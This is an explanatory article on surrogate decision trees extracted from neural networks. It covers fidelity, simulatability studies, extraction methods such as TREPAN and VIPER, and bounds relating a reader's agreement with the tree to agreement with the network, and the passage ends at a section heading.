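# Surrogate decision trees extracted from neural networks and whether people can simulate them

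## What it means to simulate a network by reading a tree

A surrogate decision tree is a small decision tree trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, usually a neural network. Someone who cannot follow the network's arithmetic can follow the tree, and may hope to use it to predict what the network will do. To test this, researchers show people an input, ask them to predict the output, and count the correct answers. They commonly treat a high count as evidence that people have understood the network.

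For this purpose, a trained neural network is a function that takes numbers describing a case and returns an answer. To get the answer, a computer multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this layer by layer. Each step is easy, but there are too many of them. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, an early work on surrogate trees by Craven and Shavlik, used networks with one hidden layer of at most forty units, each of which computes one such sum. One of its data sets described each case by 64 features. A network with 64 inputs and forty units needs 64 × 40 multiplications to reach the hidden layer and another 40 to reach the output, or 2,600 in all. At ten seconds each, a person with pencil and paper would need about seven hours to get one answer, and large networks today have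 billions of weights.

A decision tree is also a function from inputs to answers, but a person can compute a small one in their head. Each branching point holds a test that compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is income above $40,000?", and the result decides which branch to follow. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds an answer. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recorded students thinking aloud as they read a tree that sorted wines into two types. One student made three comparisons before answering "Type 2". The alcohol value of 13 was above the threshold of 11, a second measurement was below its threshold, and the sulphate value of 0.77 was above the threshold of 0.5.

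### Four answers to one input

Call the input x. Four things then need separate names:

- f(x) is the network's output.
- t(x) is the surrogate tree's output.
- h(x) is the person's answer.
- y is the true label, meaning the answer that the facts of the case bear out.

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a network that takes in twenty facts about each applicant. An analyst runs the network on many past applications and fits a tree of depth two to its outputs. The tree reads:

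- Is income above $40,000?
  - If yes: is debt above 30% of income? If so, refuse; otherwise approve.
  - If no: are savings above $5,000? If so, approve; otherwise refuse.

An applicant earns $52,000, has debts worth 20% of that, and missed three payments last year. A loan officer uses the tree to predict whether the bank's network will approve the loan. Income is above $40,000 and debt is below 30%, so the officer predicts "approve", which is what the tree outputs: h(x) = t(x) = approve. But the network has twenty inputs, including missed payments, and for this applicant the missed payments change its output to "refuse". The tree is limited to three tests, none of which uses missed payments. Suppose also that the applicant borrows the money elsewhere and pays it all back, so that y = approve. The officer's prediction then matches both the tree's output and the actual outcome, but it is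 still wrong because the task was to predict the network's output.

A mistake in following the tree can, by luck, lead someone to predict the network's output correctly. If the officer had misremembered the debt threshold as 15%, they would have predicted "refuse", which is the network's output but not the tree's. One of the students whom Bin Rawshan and colleagues recorded made this kind of mistake when working from memory, comparing a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

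### Fidelity and accuracy

How often the officer's problem comes up depends on how often the tree and the network part ways. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate tree and the network give the same output:

fidelity = Pr[t(x) = f(x)]

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's output equals the true label. The network has one accuracy, Pr[f(x) = y], and the tree has another, Pr[t(x) = y]. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as the same kind of score as accuracy, with the black box's output in the place of the truth. (A black box is a model that one can run but not read.)

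A fidelity figure means little unless the distribution of inputs is stated. A tree might match the bank's network on 95% of ordinary applicants but on far fewer of those with missed payments. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) therefore includes the set of examples and the probability distribution in its formal definition. In practice, researchers usually set aside some test cases and count how often the tree and the network agree.

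A tree's fidelity to its network can be lower than the accuracy of either model. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, Craven and Shavlik's network was 90.6% accurate and their tree was 87.6% accurate, but the tree's fidelity to the network was only 85.7%. The two models therefore disagreed on 14.3% of the test cases, and because there were only two possible answers, exactly one model was right in each of those cases. Given the network's 3-point lead in accuracy, the network alone was right on about 8.7% of all cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. In that last group, a person who followed the tree would classify the DNA correctly but mispredict the network's answer.

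Other papers use the word fidelity more loosely. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another name for "correctness" or "faithfulness", defined as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The definition above concerns only outputs, so a tree can satisfy it without resembling the network's internal workings.

### Where the simulation test comes from

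Craven and Shavlik considered a tree's comprehensibility hard to measure, so they used its size, counted in tests and symbols, as a proxy. Twenty years later, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers were still calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished several meanings, one of which was simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In Lipton's more practical version, the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.

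By this standard, being a tree does not make a model interpretable. A complete tree of depth ten holds 1,023 tests, though the decision for any one applicant uses only ten of them. A patient reader could work out that decision in a few minutes and still not know how the tree decides for everyone else. Lipton suggested that simulatability may come in two kinds, one depending on the total size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. Lipton added that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The seven-hour network above makes that believable, since it would fit on a few sheets of paper. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore keep them shallow, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard trees for this reason.

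A researcher can apply Lipton's definition by inspecting a model, but Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted experiments. They objected that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it", declaring some class of models interpretable and then building better models within that class. Their proposals included tests in which real people perform simplified tasks, and two of those tasks became standard.

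In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the output of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The loan officer's task was forward simulation with a tree as the explanation.

In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output for the input, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. An officer might try to turn an approval into a refusal by raising the applicant's debt from 20% of income to 31%. This is certain to change the tree's output, because the tree's threshold is 30%, but it may not change the network's, and the only way to find out is to run the network on the edited application. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had the experimenters make the edit and the participant predict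 the model's new output. They chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. It is also easier for the participant, who no longer has to find a change that works. Both versions are called counterfactual simulation, but their scores are hard to compare.

With these tasks, the meaning of "simulatability" changed somewhat. Lipton used the word for a model that a person could calculate by hand. In experiments it means how well a person can predict a model's output from its input, usually with the help of an explanation, without having to retrace the model's own steps. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still uses this second meaning, defining simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when provided with its explanations. In this sense, even an enormous network can be simulatable if something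 smaller predicts its outputs well.

Hase and Bansal held that a person who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why it produces its outputs. Baer and colleagues were more cautious, treating prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, and their data support this. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's classifications of time series from highlighted regions of the plots. Some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Unlike those highlights, a tree spells out a rule, but a person can recite that rule perfectly and still be wrong about the rule the network uses.

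### When the tree is not the model in use

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for an evaluation that would depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation was the model itself or a later account of a black box. In forward simulation, however, there is one function to predict if the explanation is the model itself, but two if it is a tree extracted from a network, because the tree and the network can give different outputs.

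If the bank replaces its network with the tree, t(x) and f(x) are the same function, fidelity is 100% by definition, and an officer who reads the tree correctly has predicted the bank's decision. If the bank keeps the network and only shows its staff the tree, reading the tree gives t(x), which is an estimate of f(x). Surveys classify the two arrangements separately. For example, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list decision trees under transparency and surrogate models under explainability, alongside a warning that explanations can mislead.

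People use a surrogate tree alongside the complex model, rather than replacing the model, to preserve performance. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) argues that deploying an interpretable model often means giving up accuracy. With a surrogate, the complex model stays in use, and a data scientist can look for the model's faults by reading the tree. The paper's method only requires running the model on chosen inputs, so it works on any black box. In the two main benchmarks, the black boxes were a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) and a control policy. The paper also says that the tree mirrors the complex model's computation as long as the approximation is good.

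Rudin (2018) rejects that last step in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that tests for race could copy the model's outputs fairly well. Anyone reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model discriminates directly by race. Rudin seems plainly right that matching outputs is not enough to show that a surrogate uses the same method as the model.

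Rudin also claims that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because a perfect one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. However, a tree can match a simple network on every input, in which case the bank may as well use the tree. Surrogates are of interest when the match is imperfect, and a person who reads such a tree without error still mispredicts the network some of the time.

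### Which answer counts as right

An experimenter can therefore score participants' answers against t(x), f(x) or y. Scoring against t(x) gives agreement with the tree, the share of answers that match the surrogate's output, and measures whether people can read the tree. Scoring against f(x) gives agreement with the network, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition calls for when the network is the model to be explained. Scoring against y measures whether people get the task right, which they may do from their own knowledge without learning anything about either model.

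The possible answer keys (the true labels, the network's outputs and the tree's outputs) are easy to confuse because they overlap. If a network is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject perfectly and ignores the explanation will agree with the network 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing cases their model got right with cases it got wrong, so that guessing the true label would not help. Similarly, a participant who reads a high-fidelity tree well will usually match the network, and the score alone doesn't show whether the participant has noticed where the tree and the network differ.

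Published studies differ in what they count as a correct answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote that a person's prediction should ideally match the network's output or the surrogate's, and they used the network's in their main experiment. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, point to a few experiments that asked people to predict the ground truth, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, while others asked them to predict the model's output. If a study reports that participants "answered 85% correctly", what that implies about the network depends on whether the experimenters checked the answers against the network's output f(x), the tree's output t(x) or the true label y.

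## How a decision tree is extracted from a trained network

The simplest way to extract a tree is to run the network on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and train an ordinary decision tree on those pairs as if the outputs were the true labels. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) uses this method on networks that sort polynomials by the kind of roots they have. It trains the tree on the network's outputs for the training data, then reports fidelity and accuracy separately on unseen test cases. More elaborate methods mostly train the tree the same way but change where the inputs come from.

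Most programs that grow trees, including the widely used CART, work from the top down and never revisit a choice. At each node, CART tries every feature and threshold and keeps the test that best separates the labels. It scores each group of examples by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each label's share. The impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 if the network approves half the applicants at a node, and 0 if it approves all of them.

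Suppose the bank's network approves 50 of 100 applicants. Sixty applicants earn more than $40,000, and the network approves 45 of them and 5 of the other 40. The two groups have impurities of 0.375 and about 0.219. Their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.313, so the income test reduces impurity by about 0.19 from the original 0.5. If no other test reduces it more, CART puts the income test at the top of the tree and repeats the search on each side.

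Every test divides the examples, so the lower nodes soon have few left. Craven and Shavlik had records of 303 heart patients, of which about 273 were available for training at a time. If the tests split them evenly, each of the eight nodes on the fourth level would have about 34 patients, and the algorithm would have to use those 34 to choose among thirteen features and all their thresholds. With so few patients, at least one useless test will probably look good by chance.

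Fixing this when learning from true labels requires finding more patients whose outcomes are known. But when the aim is to copy a network, labels are easy to get, because the network will produce an output for any invented patient.

### TREPAN: querying the network for new examples

Craven and Shavlik built their algorithm, TREPAN, around this advantage. Before choosing a test for a node, TREPAN gathers the training examples that satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to that node. If there are fewer than 1,000, it generates enough artificial examples to reach 1,000 and runs the network on them. It draws each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, using only values that satisfy the tests on the path. For a node that covers applicants with incomes above $40,000 and debts above 30% of income, every artificial applicant has an income and a debt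 in those ranges. Nodes at the bottom of the tree therefore have at least 1,000 examples, the same minimum as at the top.

TREPAN generates each example by drawing every feature's value separately, which ignores correlations between features. It could produce an example of a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments. The network will produce some output for this example, and the tree may use one of its few tests to copy that output.

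TREPAN's tests can also be more complex than CART's. An m-of-n test lists n conditions, and an input passes if it meets at least m of them. For the bank, a test might be "at least two of: income above $40,000, debt below 30% of income, no missed payments". An ordinary tree would need several nodes to express this. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It stops when the split no longer improves.

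TREPAN's trees can look smaller than they are because a single test can contain several conditions. In recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, its trees had an average of 10.0 tests, which contained 36.0 conditions in total. That is still far fewer than the 155 tests in the trees that C4.5, a standard program, grew from the true labels. But a person reading a TREPAN tree of depth four may have to check a dozen or more facts.

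The order in which the tree grows matters too, because the tree has a size limit. TREPAN always expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of applicants reach node A, where fidelity is 95%, and 10% reach node B, where fidelity is 70%. The disagreements at A make up 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of all applicants, and those at B make up 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. TREPAN expands B first, although far fewer applicants get there.

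TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same output from the network. In the experiments, growth also stopped at fifteen tests, the number in a complete tree of depth four. Within that limit, fidelity was 94.1% on heart disease, 92.4% on protein coding, 95.9% on predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, and 85.7% on promoters.

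TREPAN's trees also predicted the true labels more accurately than C4.5's trees on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On heart disease, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for C4.5 and 84.5% for the network. An extracted tree can therefore classify better than one trained directly on the true labels, which makes it useful even to someone with no interest in the network.

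### Sampling inside a node

Born-again trees, which Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, are also trained on invented inputs, but these inputs come from rejection sampling. The program draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards any that do not reach the node it is working on. If each test splits the inputs evenly, only one draw in 1,024 reaches a given node at depth ten, so collecting a thousand usable examples there takes about a million draws.

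Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste by choosing a distribution they can sample from directly inside any node. They fit a mixture of several Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the training inputs. Each Gaussian has a weight φ, and a centre μ and spread σ for every feature. Features vary independently within each Gaussian, but several Gaussians together can capture some of the connections between features that TREPAN loses. For example, one might cover young applicants with short credit histories, and another older applicants with long ones.

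The tests on the path to a node confine each feature i to a range from s to t, so the node is a box in the space of inputs. The program first works out how much of each cloud j lies in the box:

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, so each bracket is the chance that one feature falls within its range. The program picks a cloud with probability proportional to these amounts. It then draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the box so that every draw lands in the node.

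To choose a test, the program uses a version of Gini impurity that also counts how many inputs are affected. Write C for the conditions on the path to a node:

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

The gain from testing whether feature i is at most t is then

G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

The program estimates these probabilities from its samples and expands the leaf with the largest gain. Because H includes Pr[C], the program puts off expanding a leaf that few inputs reach, much as in TREPAN's ranking.

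Bastani and colleagues compare the extracted tree with the exact greedy tree, which is the tree this procedure would grow from unlimited samples. They prove that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of samples n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two candidate tests tie for the largest gain.

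The theorem puts no limit on how far the exact greedy tree differs from the network, so it does not guarantee that the extracted tree converges to the network. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network outputs "approve" when x₂ < 2x₁ − 0.5. On a plot, the border between approval and refusal is a slanted line, but each of the tree's tests can only split the plot along a vertical or horizontal line. The best single test is x₁ > 0.5, which agrees with the network on 87.5% of inputs. More samples locate the 0.5 threshold more precisely, but fidelity cannot exceed 87.5% unless the tree gets more tests.

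How well the method copies real networks therefore has to be measured. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees trained on the same networks' outputs. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, treating the network's outputs as the correct answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the network's) and recall (the share of the network's positive predictions that the tree also makes).

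| Task | Cases | F1 of their trees against the network | F1 of CART trees against the network | F1 of the network against the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.723 |

Their trees copied the network more closely than ordinary CART trees on all three, and also on two tasks where the network predicted a number. The dermatology result is impressive, since the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.036 to 0.003. The other two gains are small, and the prostate data covered only 97 patients. Ordinary CART already copied the network fairly well on data sets of this size.

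The extra samples had a larger effect on how consistently the method produces the same tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model and, for each pair, counted the positions where both trees had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the nodes matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. The model was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

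Even at 0.67, a third of the nodes changed from one extraction to the next while the model stayed the same. This does not imply low fidelity, because two trees with different tests can still give mostly the same outputs. But someone who reads only one tree should be slow to conclude that the model "uses" a particular threshold. Participants in the paper's user study saw a single tree, picked at random from those the algorithm had produced.

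### Trees that copy an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of a game or machine, chooses an action, receives a reward, and observes the next state. Its policy is the function from states to actions, and in current systems this is usually a neural network. Policy distillation means training a simpler model to copy the network's actions. The common recipe applies directly, with the state as x and the network's action as f(x), but the inputs now depend on which policy chooses the actions.

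Suppose a network plays the video game Pong well, and a tree learns from a recording of its games. The recording contains only the states that a good player gets into. When the tree plays, it will eventually make a small mistake, such as leaving the paddle too low. The network never left the paddle there, so the tree has no example of how to recover, and its next action may make things worse.

An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the learner play. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, it repeatedly collects states using its current policy and trains on all the data gathered so far. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to trees in an algorithm named VIPER, which works as follows:

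1. The network plays some games, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. CART grows a tree from these records.
3. The tree plays some games, and the program records each state it reaches together with the action that the network would have taken there.
4. The new records join the old ones, CART grows a new tree, and the program returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

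VIPER also gives some states more weight than others. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and let V(s) be the total from following the network throughout. Before growing each tree, VIPER resamples its records so that a state turns up in proportion to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is what the worst possible action would cost. When the ball is far away, any action will do and the weight is near zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the weight is large.

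Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama justify the weights with an example in which agreement with the network is a poor measure of a policy's quality. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. A door near the left end leads to a large prize, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left matches the network at every step except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns almost the full reward.

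The weights save a great deal of space. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, the smallest trees that reached a given score had these sizes, counting leaves as nodes:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The corridor example also shows a drawback for a person who wants to predict the network. VIPER tolerates disagreement between the tree and the network wherever a mistake has little effect on reward, but a participant who predicts the network's action from the tree is just as wrong in those states as in any other. A tree that plays perfectly may therefore be a mediocre guide to what the network does. In cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward, which reflects the ease of the task more than the behavior of the network.

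An extracted tree can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in trials. They then used a program that checks logical formulas and found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail in that case. They repaired the tree by adding a test, which makes sense if the tree will be used to play the game. But someone using the unrepaired tree to look for faults in the network would have wrongly attributed this one to it.

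*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) went back to recording only the network's own games, 1,000 per task. This is the natural choice if the network stays in control, because people will need to predict it in the states it reaches itself. VIPER's mixture suits a tree that will replace the network.

Qian and colleagues also found in practice that higher agreement with a network did not guarantee higher reward. In a moon-landing game, their tree agreed with one network on 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) agreed on 73.0%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the network's reward, while the regression earned 198.4%.

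### Training the network so that a tree can copy it

The methods so far take the network as it comes. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, instead train the network so that a small tree can copy it, which they call tree regularisation. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the network's errors small. Tree regularisation adds a penalty:

minimise: errors on the training data + λ × Ω

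To find Ω, the program fits a tree to the network's current outputs and counts the tests on the path that each training input takes. Ω is the average count, which Wu and colleagues chose as a proxy for how much work it takes to simulate the tree by hand. The number λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter average path.

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the total, and this requires knowing how a small change in the weights would change Ω. Fitting a tree is a series of all-or-nothing choices, so this can't be calculated directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network that estimates the average path length from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can replace Ω during training. As the weights change, the program keeps fitting new trees and retraining the estimator on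 recent examples.

On an artificial task, this gave networks with an average path of 10 tests and an AUC close to 0.9. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Networks with the usual penalties on large weights needed paths of over 25 tests to score as well. Seven of ten training runs from different starting points produced trees with the same structure when the penalty was strong, but the trees varied widely when it was weak.

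Even after this training, the trees copied the networks imperfectly, with fidelity ranging from 0.81 to 0.93 across eleven prediction tasks in medicine and speech. Fidelity was lowest for predicting which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. A clinician who read that tree noticed that it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death, and some young patients with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues count this as a success for readable trees because it prompted ideas about what the data had left out. But the tree and the network disagreed on about one patient in five, so the network may not make the same odd predictions. Running it on those young patients would show whether it does.

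Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue against aiming for a fidelity of 1. They want the network to differ from the tree on the examples that a small tree handles badly, since the network's extra accuracy comes from those examples. This is reasonable engineering, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the tree to predict the network, because their mistakes will tend to fall on the cases that justified using a network.

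The same paper warns that, for some networks, there may be no tree that has a fidelity of 0.95 and that a person can also simulate. It therefore divides the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive care, and fits a separate tree in each. The penalty then applies only to the region whose tree has the longest average path, so that the network cannot become simple in one region and stay complicated in another.

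Only people who control a network's training can use tree regularisation. A bank that applies it gets a new network, and its staff cannot use the new tree to learn how the old network treated last year's applicants.

### How fidelity changes with size

The slanted line shows why fidelity usually rises with tree size, but by less each time. One test agreed with that network on 87.5% of inputs. With three tests, a tree can divide x₂ at 0.5 and use a different threshold for x₁ in each half, which raises fidelity to 93.75%. Seven tests can reach 96.9% and fifteen can reach 98.4%. Each extra level of depth halves the disagreement but roughly doubles the number of tests, because the tree approximates the line with smaller and smaller steps. With twenty inputs instead of two, the tree may need steps in many directions at once and can grow much faster.

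In practice, a larger tree can also copy the training examples better but the network worse. Bastani and colleagues plotted fidelity on unseen cases against the number of nodes for two models, the diabetes forest and a cart-pole controller. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every size. They attributed the advantage at larger sizes to fresh samples, which keep tests lower in the tree from fitting chance patterns in the data. Neither model was a neural network, but this reasoning does not depend on the kind of model.

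A faithful tree can be very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used CART to copy networks that steer groups of drones, and reached a fidelity of 97.9%. The trees had about 1,800 tests per drone at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A patient person could follow one path of fifteen tests, but nobody will hold 1,800 in mind. Farooq and Iqbal wanted trees that a computer could check for safety, so the size was not an obstacle for them.

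Much of the trees' fidelity came from the choice of features. With the fourteen raw measurements that each drone receives, the trees matched the networks only 78.2% of the time. The higher figure came from giving CART fifty calculated features, such as the distance to the nearest target. A good feature can turn a slanted or curved boundary into a single threshold. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, one ratio of coefficients let a tree classify cubic polynomials perfectly with a threshold of 3.999, close to the theoretical value of 4. The networks, working from the raw coefficients, were 98.5% accurate. On the same test cases, such a tree would disagree with a network exactly where the network is wrong, so a person reading the tree would learn the mathematical rule but would not see any of the network's mistakes.

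More nodes do not guarantee higher fidelity. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18 matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched it in 63.3%. This is probably because the training labels for each state were three random draws from the network's action probabilities instead of its preferred action, so the same state could appear with conflicting labels. The paper suggests that the small tree learned the most common action while the forest averaged the conflicting labels.

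Fidelity also depends on the network's complexity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogates to small neighbourhoods of inputs and found that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. The paper's explanation is again that straight cuts along single features produce a staircase, which cannot follow the curved borders of deeper networks.

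Several studies of agents plot tree size against reward but leave out fidelity. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, and finds that rewards approach the network's as tests are added where they help most. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead cuts back a distilled tree and records the reward after each cut. These curves are useful to someone who plans to run the tree, but given the corridor example, they are weak evidence of how well a reader of the tree could predict the network.

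### Searching for the best small tree

If people can only read small trees, it makes sense to look for the best small tree, because a greedy program can produce a much worse one. Suppose the bank's network approves applicants who have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and the four combinations are equally common. Testing for either loan alone leaves half the applicants approved on each side, so the gain is zero. The procedure of Bastani and colleagues stops when the gain is zero, so it would produce a single leaf with a fidelity of 50%. A tree with three tests would copy the network perfectly.

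*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) cites a 1976 proof that finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Exact solvers have nevertheless become practical for small trees. According to *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), the fastest solvers combine branch and bound with dynamic programming. Branch and bound abandons a partly built tree once it is clear that no completed version can beat the best tree found so far. Dynamic programming stores the best subtree for each group of examples, so the solver doesn't have to recompute it when a different order of tests leads to the same group.

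Researchers developed these solvers to learn from true labels, but Vidal and Ferry note that they can learn from a network's outputs instead. The solver then minimises disagreement with the network plus a penalty for the tree's size, and can limit the tree's depth. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a way to speed up the search for an accurate tree by using a strong black-box model to guess which parts of the search to skip.

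For simulation studies, an optimal tree would establish the highest fidelity possible at a given depth. If a greedy tree of depth three has a fidelity of 85%, a better tree of the same depth may exist. If an optimal tree of depth three has a fidelity of 85%, no tree of that depth with the same available tests can do better on the inputs given to the solver, and higher fidelity requires a deeper tree, different features or a different network. This guarantee doesn't extend to new applicants, because the optimal tree can still overfit. Vidal and Ferry class it as an empirical surrogate, in contrast to trees that provably equal the original model on every input.

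## How fidelity limits what a simulation study can show

A person who answers from a surrogate tree can mispredict the network in two ways: by misreading the tree, or by reading it correctly on an input where the tree and the network differ. If an experimenter knows how often each happens, a short calculation gives the range in which the person's agreement with the network must fall. Write

- F for fidelity, Pr[t(x) = f(x)]
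- S for agreement with the tree, Pr[h(x) = t(x)]
- G for agreement with the network, Pr[h(x) = f(x)]

with all three measured on the same inputs.

Whenever the person's answer differs from the network's, the tree's output cannot equal both, so it differs from at least one of them. Hence

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ t(x)] + Pr[t(x) ≠ f(x)]

This is the triangle inequality, the rule that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going by way of a third. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, call it "well-known and easy to see" for disagreement rates. Putting in the letters gives 1 − G ≤ (1 − S) + (1 − F), or G ≥ F + S − 1. The inequality also holds when h, t and f swap places, and the other two versions give G ≤ 1 + F − S and G ≤ 1 + S − F. Together:

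F + S − 1 ≤ G ≤ 1 − |F − S|

Suppose the bank's tree has a fidelity of 0.90 and a loan officer's answers match the tree 85% of the time. Out of 100 applications, the tree and the network differ on 10, and the officer disagrees with the tree on 15. If those are 25 different applications, the officer wrongly predicts the network's answer on all of them and G is 0.75. If the 10 are all among the 15, and the officer gives the network's answer on each of the 10, the officer makes only 5 mistakes and G is 0.95.

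When there are only two possible answers, an officer who departs from the tree where it is wrong about the network must land on the network's answer, because there is no third one. Let b be the share of inputs on which both things happen. Then

G = F + S − 1 + 2b

If F + S is below 1, the two kinds of error must overlap, and b is at least 1 − F − S. The lower limit on G with two possible answers is therefore |F + S − 1|. For example, if F and S are both 0.3, G is at least 0.4. With three or more possible answers, G could be zero at those same values, because the officer could depart from a wrong tree and still be wrong.

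Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, published the same two-answer limits for a different purpose. They compared people with image-recognition networks by counting how often both were right or both were wrong about the same picture. If the tree's output takes the place of the true label, the network's accuracy becomes F, the person's accuracy becomes S, and the overlap between them becomes G. Their formula for two unrelated observers then gives the value of G when the officer is no more likely to depart from the tree where it is wrong than anywhere else:

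G = F × S + (1 − F) × (1 − S)

For the loan officer this is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. The table gives the limits for some other values, with two possible answers.

| F | S | Lowest G | G if the errors are independent | Highest G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

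It is reasonable as a first guess to treat a person's careless slips in following the tree as independent of the tree's disagreements with the network, but this is probably not exactly right. Someone who misremembers a threshold makes mistakes on cases close to it, where the tree and the network often disagree.

### Why a perfect reader scores exactly F

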